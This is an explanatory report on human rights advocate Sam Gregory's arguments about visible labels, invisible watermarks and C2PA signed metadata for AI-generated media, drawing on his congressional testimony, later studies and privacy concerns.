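# Sam Gregory on Watermarking, Disclosure and Labeling of AI-Generated Content

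## Sam Gregory, WITNESS and the three ways to mark AI content

Sam Gregory is a human rights advocate and technologist who works on video evidence, deepfakes and how to mark AI-generated media. A deepfake is a realistic image, recording or video made or altered with AI, often to show a real person doing or saying something they never did. Gregory argues that media should carry information about how people and AI tools made it. He wants the companies that build the tools and distribute the results to supply that information, because viewers cannot work it out.

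Gregory spent 25 years at WITNESS, a human rights organisation that helps people film abuses and get the footage believed, and became its executive director in 2023. He no longer holds that post; WITNESS announced that he would step down on 28 August 2026. According to Tech Policy Press' contributor page *Sam Gregory*, he is now a Visiting Scholar at American University and sits on the board of the Scott Trust, which owns The Guardian. His testimony to Congress and his best-known articles on marking AI content date from his time as head of WITNESS, which has also published a good deal on the subject by other authors.

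### From a camcorder to "Prepare, Don't Panic"

WITNESS, whose main founder was the musician Peter Gabriel, grew out of the police beating of Rodney King in Los Angeles in March 1991, which a bystander, George Holliday, filmed on a home video camera. Defence lawyers took the recording apart shot by shot, and the trial ended without a conviction. In *Straight to Video*, a late-2025 episode of the podcast Computer Says Maybe, Gregory drew the lesson that even footage that looks like plain proof needs a context in which people will accept it.

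The same difficulty came back in the Syrian war, when people dismissed real footage as staged or falsified. WITNESS and the Guardian Project, a group of mobile security developers, responded by building apps that record supporting data at the moment of filming, one of which survives as ProofMode. Gregory (2026) recalled in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* that they wanted every camera to have such a mode and took the idea to the large technology companies, including Apple, in about 2016 and 2017. "We were too early," he wrote. Gregory's proposals have always covered camera footage as well as synthetic media because he spent years working on how to show that a real video is real before he turned to marking AI content.

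WITNESS began its deepfake work in 2018 with the slogan "Prepare, Don't Panic", which Gregory explained to the Carnegie Council in an interview published in February 2024. "Don't panic" responded to headlines predicting that deepfakes would upend elections. The technology could not do that at the time, but fear of deepfakes was already a convenient way to discredit honest journalists. "Prepare" meant starting from the experience of people who had long had to verify footage and defend their own. WITNESS showed examples of deepfakes to activists and reporters, many of whom said they had never encountered one, and asked what they would want from the technology and the rules around it. It also brought together technologists, companies and civil society groups in 2018, and one recommendation from the meeting was an infrastructure of trust covering both real and AI-made media.

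By 2023 he thought the time for early preparation had passed. He testified to a Senate subcommittee on 12 September and to a House subcommittee on 8 November, reusing much of the first statement in the second. In both he repeated his old slogan and added that it was time to act.

### Why mark media at all?

Gregory discourages the common public advice to spot deepfakes by counting fingers or watching whether the person blinks. In his Senate statement, *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he called such clues "temporary failings of a process". A generator draws six fingers because of a particular weakness, which its developers then fix. After that, the advice may do harm, since someone who has learned to count fingers can take a well-drawn hand as a sign of authenticity. *Advances in Deepfake Technology* (2023), his House statement, adds that listening closely for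 errors in audio will not help for long either.

The research he cited to Congress mostly supports him. Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid reported in 2022 that people could not tell AI-made faces from real ones and found the artificial faces more trustworthy. Nils Köbis and colleagues found that people cannot detect deepfakes but believe they can. The support is weaker for cloned speech, which listeners recognised 73 per cent of the time. That is well above chance, but they still missed about one fake in four.

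Later events are better evidence that such guidance expires. In November 2023 Gregory told the House that most people could not make a convincing video of a complex scene. In the Carnegie interview he said he would doubt any claim that someone had swapped a politician's face into footage of yesterday's riot, because the tools could not yet do that. Both were reasonable judgements from an expert. In 2025 OpenAI released Sora 2, a video generator with its own social app. Gregory wrote in *Sora is here. The window to save visual truth is closing* that even experts were falling for some AI videos. He compared teaching people to find fakes by eye to teaching them to spot forged banknotes by hand while the forgers' printers improve daily.

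His second reason, which would hold even if the clues lasted, is that people scrolling through a feed do not inspect each clip. He said on the podcast that even those who hunt deepfakes for a living do not do so while scrolling. People can be sceptical about only a small part of what they see.

WITNESS also works on detection, which means judging after the fact whether AI made or altered something. Its Deepfakes Rapid Response Force passes suspect material from journalists and fact-checkers to forensic specialists. Gregory considers detection essential for important cases but unworkable as a filter for the whole internet. He told the House that detection at scale was unlikely to exceed 85 to 90 per cent accuracy even in the best case. Suppose detection software is right nine times in ten about both real and synthetic clips, and a feed holds 900 real clips and 100 synthetic ones. The software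 will catch 90 of the synthetic clips and wrongly flag 90 of the real ones, so half of its warnings will be false. Gregory added in 2025 that the tools do worse on poor-quality files and on material from countries such as Sudan and Myanmar, where WITNESS's partners often need them most.

False warnings matter because some people benefit from them. Gregory uses the term "liar's dividend," from the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron, for the advantage someone gains by dismissing real evidence as AI-generated. Liars can do this without faking anything because everyone knows that fakes are possible and that checking is slow. Gregory's Sora article describes a walkie-talkie recording of military leaders calling for attacks on civilians. Detection tools suggested that it might be authentic, but they work poorly on under-represented languages and unusual formats, and the uncertainty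 made it possible to deny that the recording was real. Other human rights groups have asked WITNESS to confirm in advance that evidence of atrocities is real, because they expect people to call it fake.

In the same article, Gregory said that someone had dismissed real content as an AI fabrication in one third of the cases WITNESS had recently worked on. His earlier estimates sound higher. In 2023 he told both houses of Congress that the liar's dividend was the most common kind of incident in WITNESS's deepfake casework, and a few months later he told the Carnegie Council that it made up "maybe the majority" of cases. The share might have dropped because better tools led to more actual fakes, or just because the earlier estimates were loose guesses. Gregory didn't say how many cases the one-third figure was based on, and cases reach WITNESS because somebody already disputes them. The figure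 is good evidence that people regularly make false claims of fakery about contested, high-stakes material, but it doesn't show how often they do so online.

Because of the liar's dividend, marking also has to help people show where genuine footage came from. A label on AI-made videos may warn viewers about a fake, but it doesn't help an activist whose real footage a government calls synthetic. Gregory therefore told the Senate that it would be hard to deal with AI content separately from the wider question of provenance, meaning information about where a piece of media came from and what was done to it. He would allow the law to require disclosure for AI content in certain cases, but would keep provenance tools for ordinary camera footage strictly voluntary, largely because of the privacy risks.

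### Three things called "watermarking"

Legislators addressing this problem usually use the word "watermarking". Gregory complained to the Senate that the word had become a catch-all for three different techniques, and told the Carnegie Council that lawmakers often did not know which one they meant.

A **visible label** is a notice that a viewer can see or hear, such as the words "Made with AI" on an image. Viewers don't need software to read it, but it can hold very little information.

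An **invisible watermark** is a signal embedded in the content itself that software can read but people cannot perceive. Gregory's usual example is Google's SynthID, released in August 2023. It places a pattern in the pixels of a generated image, which a matching detector can later look for. Developers can also build the watermark into the model so that the images it generates already carry it, as Meta's researchers did with a method called Stable Signature.

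**Signed metadata** is a record, attached to a file, of how someone made and edited it. The camera or program writes the record and signs it cryptographically so that later tampering can be detected. Other programs can add entries as the file changes. The main example is the open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which users see as Content Credentials. Adobe and Microsoft were early adopters.

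The differences show up once a piece of media has a history. Gregory asked the Carnegie Council's listeners to imagine an image from an AI generator that someone edits, partly redacts, drops into a video and overlays with a voiceover and some text from ChatGPT. An invisible watermark in the original image could reveal that a certain model produced that one ingredient. A visible label on the finished video could say that AI was involved somewhere. Only a running record of the kind that signed metadata provides could list the steps in order, and this mix of AI and human ingredients is what Gregory calls the "recipe". (He mentioned one more technique that people confuse with these. Fingerprinting computes a short code from a file so that a platform can recognise copies of it, as platforms do with terrorist material, and adds nothing to the file.)

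The type of mark a lawmaker should require depends on its purpose. An invisible watermark is suited to tracing an image to the model that made it. A bill on election advertising may need little more than a visible label, and Gregory has called that a fairly easy case because it is so narrow. Explaining to the public how AI was used in an ordinary video is much harder. A statute that only requires "a watermark" does not specify which of these purposes it should serve. Gregory does not always use the terms strictly. In the Senate statement he switches between "visible labels" and "visible watermarks", and in the Sora article he asks for "visible and invisible watermarking" alongside metadata. But he consistently keeps signed metadata separate, and most of his argument depends on that distinction.

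He also uses a simpler division from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together technology companies, media organisations and civil society groups. Its framework for synthetic media, to which WITNESS contributed, separates direct from indirect disclosure. Direct disclosure is what the audience can perceive unaided, such as labels and disclaimers that add context. Indirect disclosure is machine-readable and includes invisible watermarks and signed metadata. An indirect disclosure can lead to a direct one, as when a platform finds signed metadata in an upload and shows the viewer a label. Without some such step, ordinary viewers learn nothing from an indirect disclosure. This was one of Gregory's objections to Sora 2, whose videos carried C2PA metadata that most viewers had no easy way to see.

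### A participant in the standard

Gregory is not a neutral judge of these techniques. He told both houses of Congress that he does "not speak for the C2PA," but that WITNESS is a member, has taken part in its technical working group and co-chaired the group's taskforce on threats and harms. Gregory himself served as co-chair.

This began with WITNESS's *Ticks or It Didn't Happen* (2019), a report Gregory wrote with Gabriela Ivens. It drew on ProofMode and similar apps to set out fourteen dilemmas for anyone building what WITNESS called authenticity infrastructure. They included whom such a system would exclude, whether governments could use it for surveillance, and what would happen if viewers trusted its checkmarks too much. When companies began to design a shared standard soon afterwards, WITNESS took the list to them. Gregory said on the podcast that it did so because groups that had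 arrived late to social media could make only small changes, and the people most exposed to harm had the least influence. He credits the early start with some results, notably a Google phone in 2025 that could show a photo was authentic while protecting the owner's privacy.

Because of this history, he knows the standard in unusual detail and also has a reason to think well of it. On the podcast he called the existing standards generally pretty good on human rights. In his Sora article he blames what went wrong on OpenAI and other companies, which he thinks invest far too little in engineering, and asks lawmakers to make that investment compulsory. Someone who had no part in C2PA might ask more insistently whether the design itself is to blame for metadata so often going missing between platforms. But in September 2026, after a briefing from Apple, he also welcomed the company's system for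 signing photographs at the camera sensor, which is separate from C2PA, and listed unanswered questions about it.

WITNESS has stayed in the coalition, as its *It’s getting harder but not impossible to film verify and preserve* (2026) shows. Its staff are sober about the work's progress. In November 2026, Gregory's former colleagues Castellanos and Santos (2026) wrote in *Do We Need a Right to Reality?* that provenance may help only when it is present and preserved, and that most content still carries none.

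## What labels, watermarks and signed metadata can and cannot do

Labels, watermarks and signed metadata can each disappear from a file, but for different reasons, and an edit that destroys one may leave another intact. This is why Gregory argues for using them together.

### Visible labels

An AI tool, a creator or a platform can add a visible label, such as a logo in the corner, a spoken disclaimer at the start or a line of text beside the post. Gregory finds labels useful for election advertising, but he told the Senate that people can easily crop, mask or remove them, and that specialised tools can do so without leaving a trace. Labels can also be lost by accident. In his written answers after the hearing, he described a long AI-made video with a disclaimer at the start. Someone cuts a clip that leaves out the disclaimer, and another person reposts it.

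Gregory wrote in 2025 that OpenAI's watermarks on Sora 2 videos were "easily removed". Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study, cite a report from early October 2025 that Sora watermark removers were flooding the web. They think a novice could remove a visible label. Spreading the label across much of the picture makes removal harder, but also makes the picture less usable.

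Young and colleagues raise a second problem, forgery, which Gregory barely discusses in his testimony. Anyone can paste an "AI-generated" label onto a real photograph. For the people WITNESS works with, that could be worse than removal, because it helps anyone who wants to discredit their footage. Platforms could guard against this by comparing any label already on an upload with the file's signed metadata, if it has any.

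### Invisible watermarks

An invisible watermark usually holds little more than an identifying number, but it stays with the content. Gregory told the House that these watermarks were increasingly robust to cropping, filters, colour changes and compression.

That was fair for the edits he listed, but research from 2025 that Young and colleagues cite shows that other edits can remove watermarks. The winners of a watermark-removal competition erased nearly all the marks with little damage to the images. Another team found that editing a picture with a diffusion model, the kind of AI behind many image generators, could break watermarks built to survive conventional edits. The second result probably matters more in everyday use, because people who touch up a picture with AI may remove a watermark without knowing it was there.

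Gregory's main objection was about who can read the mark. He told the House that a platform might not confidently detect a watermark from another company's image generator, and that ordinary people could not be expected to try one detector after another. He asked for shared standards. But if a detector is widely available, attackers can test altered files against it until they learn how to remove or forge the mark. Young and colleagues therefore want extra safeguards, such as several watermarks or separate keys, before a company opens its detector to the public. A company can instead license the detector to platforms and journalists. This would help with moderation, but a fact-checker in a small newsroom would still need the company's permission.

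### Watermarks in text

In written answers connected with his testimony, Gregory said there was no "standardized, robust method" for leaving detectable traces in chatbot text. He knew text watermarking existed, since the same answers cite University of Maryland research on it, but he considered it not reliable enough and lacking a common standard.

Since then, large companies have begun to watermark the text their chatbots write. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, said it would do so for future models. According to *How Claude's text watermarking works*, Anthropic and several other major providers were making the change to comply with the EU AI Act. Anthropic has since added the watermark to older models too.

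A language model gives each possible next word a probability and then draws one at random. Claude's watermark makes that draw depend on a secret key. In an example from Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work*, a word with a 70 per cent chance still comes up about 70 per cent of the time, so readers notice nothing. Someone with the key can count how often the word choices in a text match it.

The count is informative only over many choices. Anthropic has not published its scoring thresholds, but a hypothetical case shows why. If unmarked text matched the key half the time and marked text 65 per cent of the time, a marked passage with 20 usable choices would show about 13 matches, and about one unmarked passage in eight would show at least as many by chance. With 200 choices, the marked passage would show about 130 matches, and fewer than one unmarked passage in 10,000 would reach that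 number. Short texts are therefore hard to test, and United Nations University notes that the EU's code of practice excludes texts under 200 tokens (words or pieces of words). Factual passages are also hard to test, because often only one word is right.

Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* acknowledges most of the mark's other limits. Heavy editing, paraphrasing or translation can erase it. The key also works only for Claude. Anthropic cannot identify text from another AI, even if that text has its own watermark, according to a company statement quoted by the technology site Android Authority. Gregory described the same interoperability problem for images.

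A positive result can also mislead. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) pointed out that press officers' own writing could carry an AI signature even if they used Claude only to tidy it up or translate it. In 2023, Gregory warned the Senate about a similar problem for dyslexic people and non-native speakers who use AI to make their writing clearer.

Few people can test text for Claude's watermark. Anthropic offers its text detector in a private preview to regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and some other organisations. Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude* describes a public tool that reads signed metadata in files but does not check text. Stellman (2026) observed in November, in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, that most people still could not test for the mark.

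Gregory's 2023 remark is now about half out of date. Major providers are adopting text watermarks, but they don't share a common one, and none is robust in the sense he meant. Young and colleagues judged in January 2026 that every method of watermarking text was vulnerable to paraphrasing.

### Open models

Companies that run their own models can add marks before users receive the output. That does not work for open-weight models, because people who run a model on their own computers can switch the marking off. Gregory told the House that Everypixel Journal estimated people had made more than 11 billion images with models from three open-source repositories.

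Gregory wanted to keep open models. They allow outside researchers to look for bias, and people whom the large companies serve badly can adapt them to their own languages and circumstances. He suggested to the Senate that the mark be added earlier, in the model itself or in its training data.

Meta's Stable Signature takes the first approach. Gregory called it promising because it could trace an image back to its source and work across different versions of the same model. He had more doubts about marking training data. Developers had already used many datasets that contained no marks, and small companies and independent programmers might not have the means to add reliable ones. If the people writing the rules assumed otherwise, a few large firms could become more dominant. It was also unclear who should decide to mark a dataset, since most of the people whose work it contains had never agreed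 to let that work be used for training.

Building the mark into the model means users can't easily turn it off. But someone with the skill to retrain a model may be able to train the mark out again, and no new technique can change the unmarked models that people have already downloaded. Young and colleagues expect malicious content from open-source models to carry no marks. Gregory's remedy would probably increase marking among people who use open models with their default settings, but it would do much less about those who want to deceive.

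### Signed metadata

Software that signs a C2PA record computes a hash of the content, a short code that changes if the content changes. It stores the hash in the record and signs the record with a digital certificate. A program that reads the file checks that the signer is on a trusted list and computes the hash again. If someone has altered the content or the record since it was signed, the check fails.

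Gregory values this resistance to tampering, as well as the record's history of edits. But the record can be separated from the content. Gregory complained in 2025 that Sora's metadata "is usually lost when content moves between platforms". Young and colleagues also write that a screenshot doesn't keep the record and that some social media sites strip it from uploaded files. Gregory gave no count to support "usually", and Young and colleagues don't give a rate either.

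A valid signature also doesn't prove that the record is true. Young and colleagues trust records signed in a secure cloud service much more than those signed on an offline device. The owner of an ordinary personal computer controls all its software and could make it sign a false statement, but phones are better protected. The latest versions of the standard let a certificate show how secure the signing device was, though there is no settled way to present that to the public. The lower trust in offline signing is a problem for WITNESS's partners, who may have to film without a connection. Young and colleagues want secure hardware in more capture devices partly for such cases.

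More makers of cameras and AI tools are supporting the standard. Google's Pixel 10 and recent cameras from Leica, Nikon and Canon can write C2PA records, and Claude attaches them to supported files. But Young and colleagues expect that most files people check will have no usable record until C2PA is more common.

### One clip, four steps

Suppose someone makes a short video with a commercial AI generator that applies all three marks: a logo in the corner, an invisible watermark and a C2PA record.

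| Step | Visible label | Invisible watermark | Signed metadata |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user downloads the clip | Present | Present | Present |
| The user crops it | Gone if the logo was in the part cut away | Probably readable | Updated if the editing program supports C2PA; otherwise missing, or no longer a match for the clip |
| The user uploads it to a social platform | Gone, unless the platform detects another mark and adds its own label | Probably readable, though compression may weaken it | Kept by some platforms and stripped by others |
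| Someone records the post off the screen and shares it on a second platform | Any label shown beside the original post stays behind | Uncertain | Gone |

By the last step only the invisible watermark has much chance of surviving, and the second platform needs access to the right detector to find it. If the clip had come from an open-weight model with the marking switched off, there would have been nothing to find at any step. If the editing program and both platforms supported C2PA and the last person shared the file itself, viewers on the second platform could open the record and see that someone had cropped an AI-made video.

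### Combining the marks

Gregory told both houses of Congress that no single technique would be enough. He said an effective system would probably need signed metadata covering AI-made, ordinary and mixed media, plus visible labels or invisible watermarks confirming the use of AI. For critical government messages, he wanted several marks at once, so that one could back up another and people with different tools could check the content.

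The Microsoft study examines this idea in detail, but it is not an outside assessment. Microsoft co-founded C2PA, and Young and colleagues thank both Gregory and Castellanos for feedback. They assumed favourable conditions, in which a secure online service had made and signed the media, added an invisible watermark and stored a fingerprint, and a database linked all three to the same C2PA record. They then worked out what a checking program might find after various attacks and errors.

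They identified 60 combinations of results, of which 20 justified high confidence in where the file came from. These 20 come down to two situations. Either the C2PA record is still attached and passes its checks, or the record is missing but the watermark leads to a stored copy of it, and the hash in that copy matches the file. The second situation is a good argument for layered marking, because the watermark recovers a record that a platform has thrown away. (The 20 out of 60 is a count of possible outcomes. It doesn't mean that anyone could verify a third of the files online.)

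The match has to be exact, however. In the example above, the user cropped the clip before uploading it, so even an intact watermark would lead only to the record of the original video, and Young and colleagues would treat the result as low confidence. Compression by a platform can have the same effect. Layering therefore works best for unaltered files, but the clips that cause trouble have often been edited and reposted several times.

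Young and colleagues advise companies to consider showing the public only high-confidence results and leaving the rest to forensic investigators. They worry that an accurate mark can mislead. For example, someone might use an AI tool to make a trivial change to a real photograph and get back an image with an AI watermark. A simple detector would report AI involvement, which would help anyone who wants to call the photograph fake. A full C2PA record could show the original and the area that changed. This supports Gregory's view that people need to see the recipe and not just a verdict of "AI" or "not AI".

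If platforms followed the advice strictly, viewers of the cropped clip would get no warning, even if the platform could still read the watermark. Young and colleagues would accept platforms showing weaker results if they clearly distinguished them from strong ones. A cautious notice that a clip seems to include AI-generated material would be closer to what Gregory had in mind for watermarks, and seems the better choice for a wholly synthetic video.

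### Content with no readable mark

Gregory wants detection tools for material that has no provenance information or that someone has altered to defeat forensic analysis. Young and colleagues similarly describe detection as a last resort for media without marks and as the main defence when people misuse open-source models.

Young and colleagues speculate that Microsoft's own detectors could be right about 95 per cent of the time on media from known generators that nobody has altered to fool them. That is above the ceiling of 85 to 90 per cent that Gregory gave the House in 2023, but it is for easier conditions. Off-the-shelf image detectors did much worse in research that Young and colleagues cite. On difficult test sets, fewer than 70 per cent of the images these tools flagged as AI-made really were. Deliberate attacks have cut the share of deepfakes that some detectors catch to below 30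 per cent.

As detectors improve, people will trust them more, so their remaining mistakes will do more damage. Detectors also cannot settle disputes in which someone calls a real video fake. Young and colleagues consider a digital signature on the original file the only protection worth trusting in such cases.

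## What a disclosure should say, and what it should not reveal

The AI Disclosure Act, a bill before Congress in 2023, would have required everything a generative AI system produced to carry the same disclaimer that artificial intelligence had generated it. Gregory thought such a notice would often give viewers too little information, but he also worried that governments could learn too much from a more detailed one.

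### A phone video with a synthetic voice

In a written answer to the Senate, Gregory gave the example of a phone video with synthetic audio in only part of it. He wrote that simply indicating the presence of AI "may not be that helpful" unless viewers also learn how and where AI was used.

Suppose a video shows police breaking up a march, and an AI tool produced the voice heard between 0:40 and 1:00. The person who filmed it may have replaced a witness's voice so that the police can't recognise her. Or someone may have fabricated an officer's order to open fire.

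| | "Made with AI" label | Recipe |
|---|---|---|
| What viewers learn | AI was involved somewhere | A phone recorded the pictures and most of the sound; an AI tool generated the voice from 0:40 to 1:00 |
| If the voice protects a witness | They may dismiss real footage of the police | They may want to check the witness's words, but have no new reason to doubt the pictures |
| If the voice is an invented order | They may reject the real pictures along with the order, or ignore the label and believe both | They know that the order is the part to question |

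The recipe is the same in both cases, so it can't show whether the person who added the voice was honest. It does limit the doubt to twenty seconds of audio. The binary label would make the footage much easier for a government to dismiss.

Gregory and Vazquez Llorente (2023), in *Regulating Transparency in Audiovisual Generative AI*, made a similar argument about another bill, the AI Labeling Act. (Raquel Vazquez Llorente was then a head of law and policy at WITNESS.) The bill called for a conspicuous notice when AI materially changed what a reasonable person would take from a piece of media. They pointed out that a change of a second or two could meet that test, as could one that affected only the sound. Users would decide what counted as material, but developers would be liable, so companies might completely block some uses, such as political satire.

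A binary flag also becomes less informative as AI spreads through ordinary editing tools. Gregory told the Senate that most audiovisual content already involved AI. Meta hurriedly changed its "Made with AI" label to "AI Info" after users complained that it had wrongly flagged their images, according to *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025).

Gregory would still keep plain notices for some purposes. He wrote that people have a right to know when they are viewing "substantively AI-based content", particularly where a reasonable person wouldn't expect it. If a video is wholly synthetic, a plain notice covers most of how it was made.

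### What labels do to belief

Höltervennhoff and colleagues paid 1,354 people in the United States and the EU to judge 24 social media posts, each of which paired a true or false claim with an AI-generated or human-made image. A control group saw no labels, another group saw "AI-Generated" on every AI image, and a third saw labelling that was wrong on one in three posts.

The labels made participants slightly better at rejecting false claims with AI images, which they did 84.9 per cent of the time when the image had a label and 82.1 per cent when it didn't. But the people who saw labels were less willing to believe true claims illustrated with AI images, and more willing to believe false claims illustrated with human-made ones. Overall, they were very slightly worse at telling true claims from false. They seem to have read "AI-generated" as "false", which Gregory had told the Senate a label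 should not mean. About three quarters of them still wanted such labels on real platforms.

These are small effects from a short online survey. The researchers found too few real examples of AI images with true captions, so they wrote the captions themselves, and the side effect on true captions probably matters less for now. The extra belief in human-made images is more worrying, because people have long spread falsehoods by putting misleading captions on real photographs, which an AI label does not address.

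Labels on text also cause distrust. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports an experiment in which a probability sample of UK adults read an article, and half were told that AI had generated it. Those readers thought it less accurate, but the label's other effects were limited. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) suggests that this happens because readers assume AI did the whole job. If so, a disclosure that describes a smaller role for AI should cause less distrust, which is a good argument for the recipe.

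The evidence that more detail helps is weaker. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) recruited 40 people around a research campus and analysed the 34 who had noticed the disclosures. Everyone read four news articles with no disclosure, then eight more with either a one-line notice or a detailed one. The detailed notice listed what AI had done, confirmed that a human had reviewed the article and gave an address for reporting errors.

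Trust in lifestyle articles averaged 9.2 out of 15 with the detailed disclosure, 10.2 with the one-line disclosure and 9.9 with none. Trust in political articles was almost the same in all three cases. Readers were willing to subscribe to the outlet after 28 per cent of sessions with the detailed disclosure, 44 per cent with the one-line disclosure and 50 per cent with none. Yet 22 of the 34 readers said they preferred the detailed disclosure.

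This was a small study, and the overall drop in subscriptions fell just short of statistical significance. The detailed notice also included editorial assurances that wouldn't be part of a recipe and may have put readers off. Lower trust isn't always a failure either, since someone who learns that AI drafted most of an article may have good reason to trust it less. Still, the result is some evidence against the expectation that a fuller explanation will reassure people.

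Eight of the 11 participants who preferred one line suggested a sensible compromise, a short notice that readers could open for more. That would suit the recipe well, provided people open it. *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* (2026), which draws on the same experiment, warns that readers may take the presence of a long disclosure as proof of openness and scroll past it.

More detail would not have helped in a case Gregory described in 2025, an AI video in which a fictional protester confessed to an act of violence. The video had AI labels, but people who shared it believed it was real. Gregory didn't describe the labels or say how many people were fooled, so we can't tell from this case alone whether they missed the labels or ignored them.

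Experiments suggest that deepfakes can influence people even after a clear warning. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) found that a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or a moral transgression kept influencing viewers after an explicit warning that it was fake. They ran three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, from August 2026, reports a similar result for a video accusing someone of wrongdoing. A specific warning made the video seem less reliable but only partly reduced its effect on judgements of guilt.

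*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compares labels about how media was made with labels about its potential to mislead. Gregory's recipe is the first kind. For the protester video, a notice that the confession never happened would be more relevant, but someone would first have to establish that, and provenance data isn't enough to do so.

### The stigma objection

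In August 2026, Mike Masnick objected to Anthropic's new text watermark in Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter*. He argued that a watermark reduces every use of AI to the question of whether someone used it at all. He had no sympathy for people who wanted to cheat, but he feared that people hostile to any use of AI would use detectors against those who use it reasonably. In a follow-up, Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, he gave non-native English speakers and some disabled communities as examples of such users.

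Gregory had raised much the same problem with the Senate in 2023, on behalf of dyslexic people as well as non-native speakers. But he took it as a reason to design disclosure carefully, whereas Masnick thinks the EU was legislating against a threat that never really materialised. WITNESS's casework makes Masnick's view hard to accept. Their positions are closer than they seem, though, because Masnick says the biggest problem with deepfakes is the liar's dividend, where people dismiss real recordings of their own misbehaviour as fake.

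Masnick's objection is stronger for text than for video. A text watermark can suggest that a model chose the words, but it has no room to explain that the author wrote a letter in Portuguese and asked for a translation. A file's metadata can hold that explanation, but it is lost when people copy the words into an email. So the recipe, Gregory's answer to the stigma, is hardest to provide where Masnick sees the most harm. For now Anthropic limits who can test for its watermark, which also limits who can use it to make accusations. Opening the detector to small newsrooms would help with the access problem Gregory has complained about, but it would also increase the risk of such accusations.

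### Implied truth and implied falsehood

People can also misread provenance for ordinary camera footage. Gregory asked the Senate to compare a citizen journalist whose real footage has no credentials with a foreign state-sponsored television channel that uses them. The journalist may lack the technology to add credentials, or adding them may put her in danger. The channel's credentials may accurately record how it made its videos even though its journalism is unreliable.

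A viewer who treats credentials as proof of honesty will trust the channel and suspect the journalist. Gregory calls these effects "implied truth" and "implied falsehood", respectively. Both reactions mistake what the record covers, since it can't show whether the presenter is lying.

Some people will always be at a disadvantage when content without provenance is compared with content that has it. In 2019, WITNESS listed among its concerns users of older and niche hardware and people whose modified phones could not capture verifiable footage. Jacobo Castellanos of WITNESS wrote in March 2025 that a significant portion of online content will always lack traceable provenance.

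In the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, participants trusted unlabelled images more once they had seen AI labels on others. Camera credentials could have the opposite effect, making footage without them look suspicious. Höltervennhoff and colleagues recommend exploring ways to certify authentic content and praise YouTube's "Captured with a camera" notice. The notice is useful, but Gregory's citizen journalist may be unable to get one.

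### "How", not "who"

This is partly why Gregory wants provenance for non-AI footage to be opt-in. If the law required it, the journalist's missing credentials would be evidence that she had broken the law, as well as a reason for suspicion.

Gregory told the Senate that the public needs to know how people used AI in making content, but that this shouldn't require a link to "who" made the content or instructed the tool. In his view, no system should collect personally identifiable information by default, although users could choose to add it once they understood what they were sharing. He also thinks people need to be able to redact sensitive details and remain anonymous.

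Gregory drew on the history of "real name" policies, which required people to use their actual names on social platforms. He cited a 2014 article by Jillian York and Dia Kayyali about the harm that Facebook's policy could do to LGBTQ people. He also mentioned survivors of domestic violence, for whom losing anonymity can be life-threatening. A rule that is harmless to most users may be dangerous for a few, and those few are often the people WITNESS works with. He feared that governments would use provenance systems to collect personal information for surveillance and to stifle free expression. He and Vazquez Llorente added that badly designed mandates could deter whistleblowers.

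A woman whose face appears in a sexual deepfake may badly want to know who made it, and a disclosure limited to the tools used will not tell her. Investigators would have to get the maker's identity from the AI company or the platform, if either kept it. Gregory's position makes most sense if one thinks, as he does, that attaching a name to every file would expose many more people than it would help.

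### The filmmaker's export settings

In July 2026 WITNESS published *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, which tests the standard against seven fictional scenarios. These show how harm could happen, but not how often it does. Castellanos presented the report in Geneva. Gregory still led WITNESS at the time, but the report is the organisation's and not a statement by him.

Masnick opens his follow-up article with a scenario in which a documentary filmmaker uses C2PA-enabled software because her distributors require it. She gave her name, email address and country when she installed it. By default, the program adds her account details to every file she exports, and the option to stop this is in an advanced settings panel she has never opened. She films managers confronting workers who are trying to organise. She sends the clip anonymously to a press freedom group abroad, but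 the file still contains her name.

She hasn't used AI, and C2PA didn't require her name. According to C2PA's *Due Diligence Actions*, nobody needs to supply sensitive information to use the standard, and since version 2.0 "controlled assertions", a class of statements in the record, cannot include explicit personal information. Her name was added through a separate identity extension that the software maker had switched on. So a standard can meet Gregory's conditions while a product built on it breaks them. In 2023 he had warned that C2PA's privacy protections would need defending as the standard was widely adopted. In this case, defending them would mean turning the identity extension off by default.

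Default settings won't protect anonymity if a government demands names. The report notes that, without any change to the specification, a state could require journalists to register their identity before their work could carry verified credentials. C2PA's *Initial Adoption Assessment* also lists surveillance and invasive identification schemes among the possible harms.

Gregory's 2023 limits mainly protect the people who make media, but the report also describes a danger to viewers. Checking a record can require the viewer's device to contact an outside server, which may log who checked which video, when and from where. A viewer in a repressive country could therefore reveal what she has been watching by following the usual advice to verify it.

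### Durable, detailed and anonymous

Gregory wants marks that last but that people can redact, and these aims can conflict. Suppose the filmmaker notices her name and strips the metadata, but her software has also added an invisible watermark that leads to a stored copy of the record. Anyone with the right detector might then recover her name. C2PA recommends that software makers keep such watermarks optional and that creators learn about the trade-offs. Keeping them optional would protect her, but it would also let someone who wants to deceive people decline them.

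A better solution is to put only information that nobody should need to hide in the lasting mark. In the phone video, that mark could show that AI generated the voice from 0:40 to 1:00, while the place, time and device were stored in a part of the record that the maker could remove. This fits Gregory's view that only AI disclosure should be compulsory. Such a system would take careful engineering, and he and Vazquez Llorente acknowledged that redaction becomes more complex when synthetic and real material share a file.

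A detailed recipe is harder to reconcile with anonymity, because a record of how content was made can reveal who made it. In another of WITNESS's scenarios, a human rights organisation documents war crimes and keeps its name out of the credentials, but it uses the same software to publish under its own name in safer regions. A hostile state compares the two sets of records and finds the same tool signature in both.

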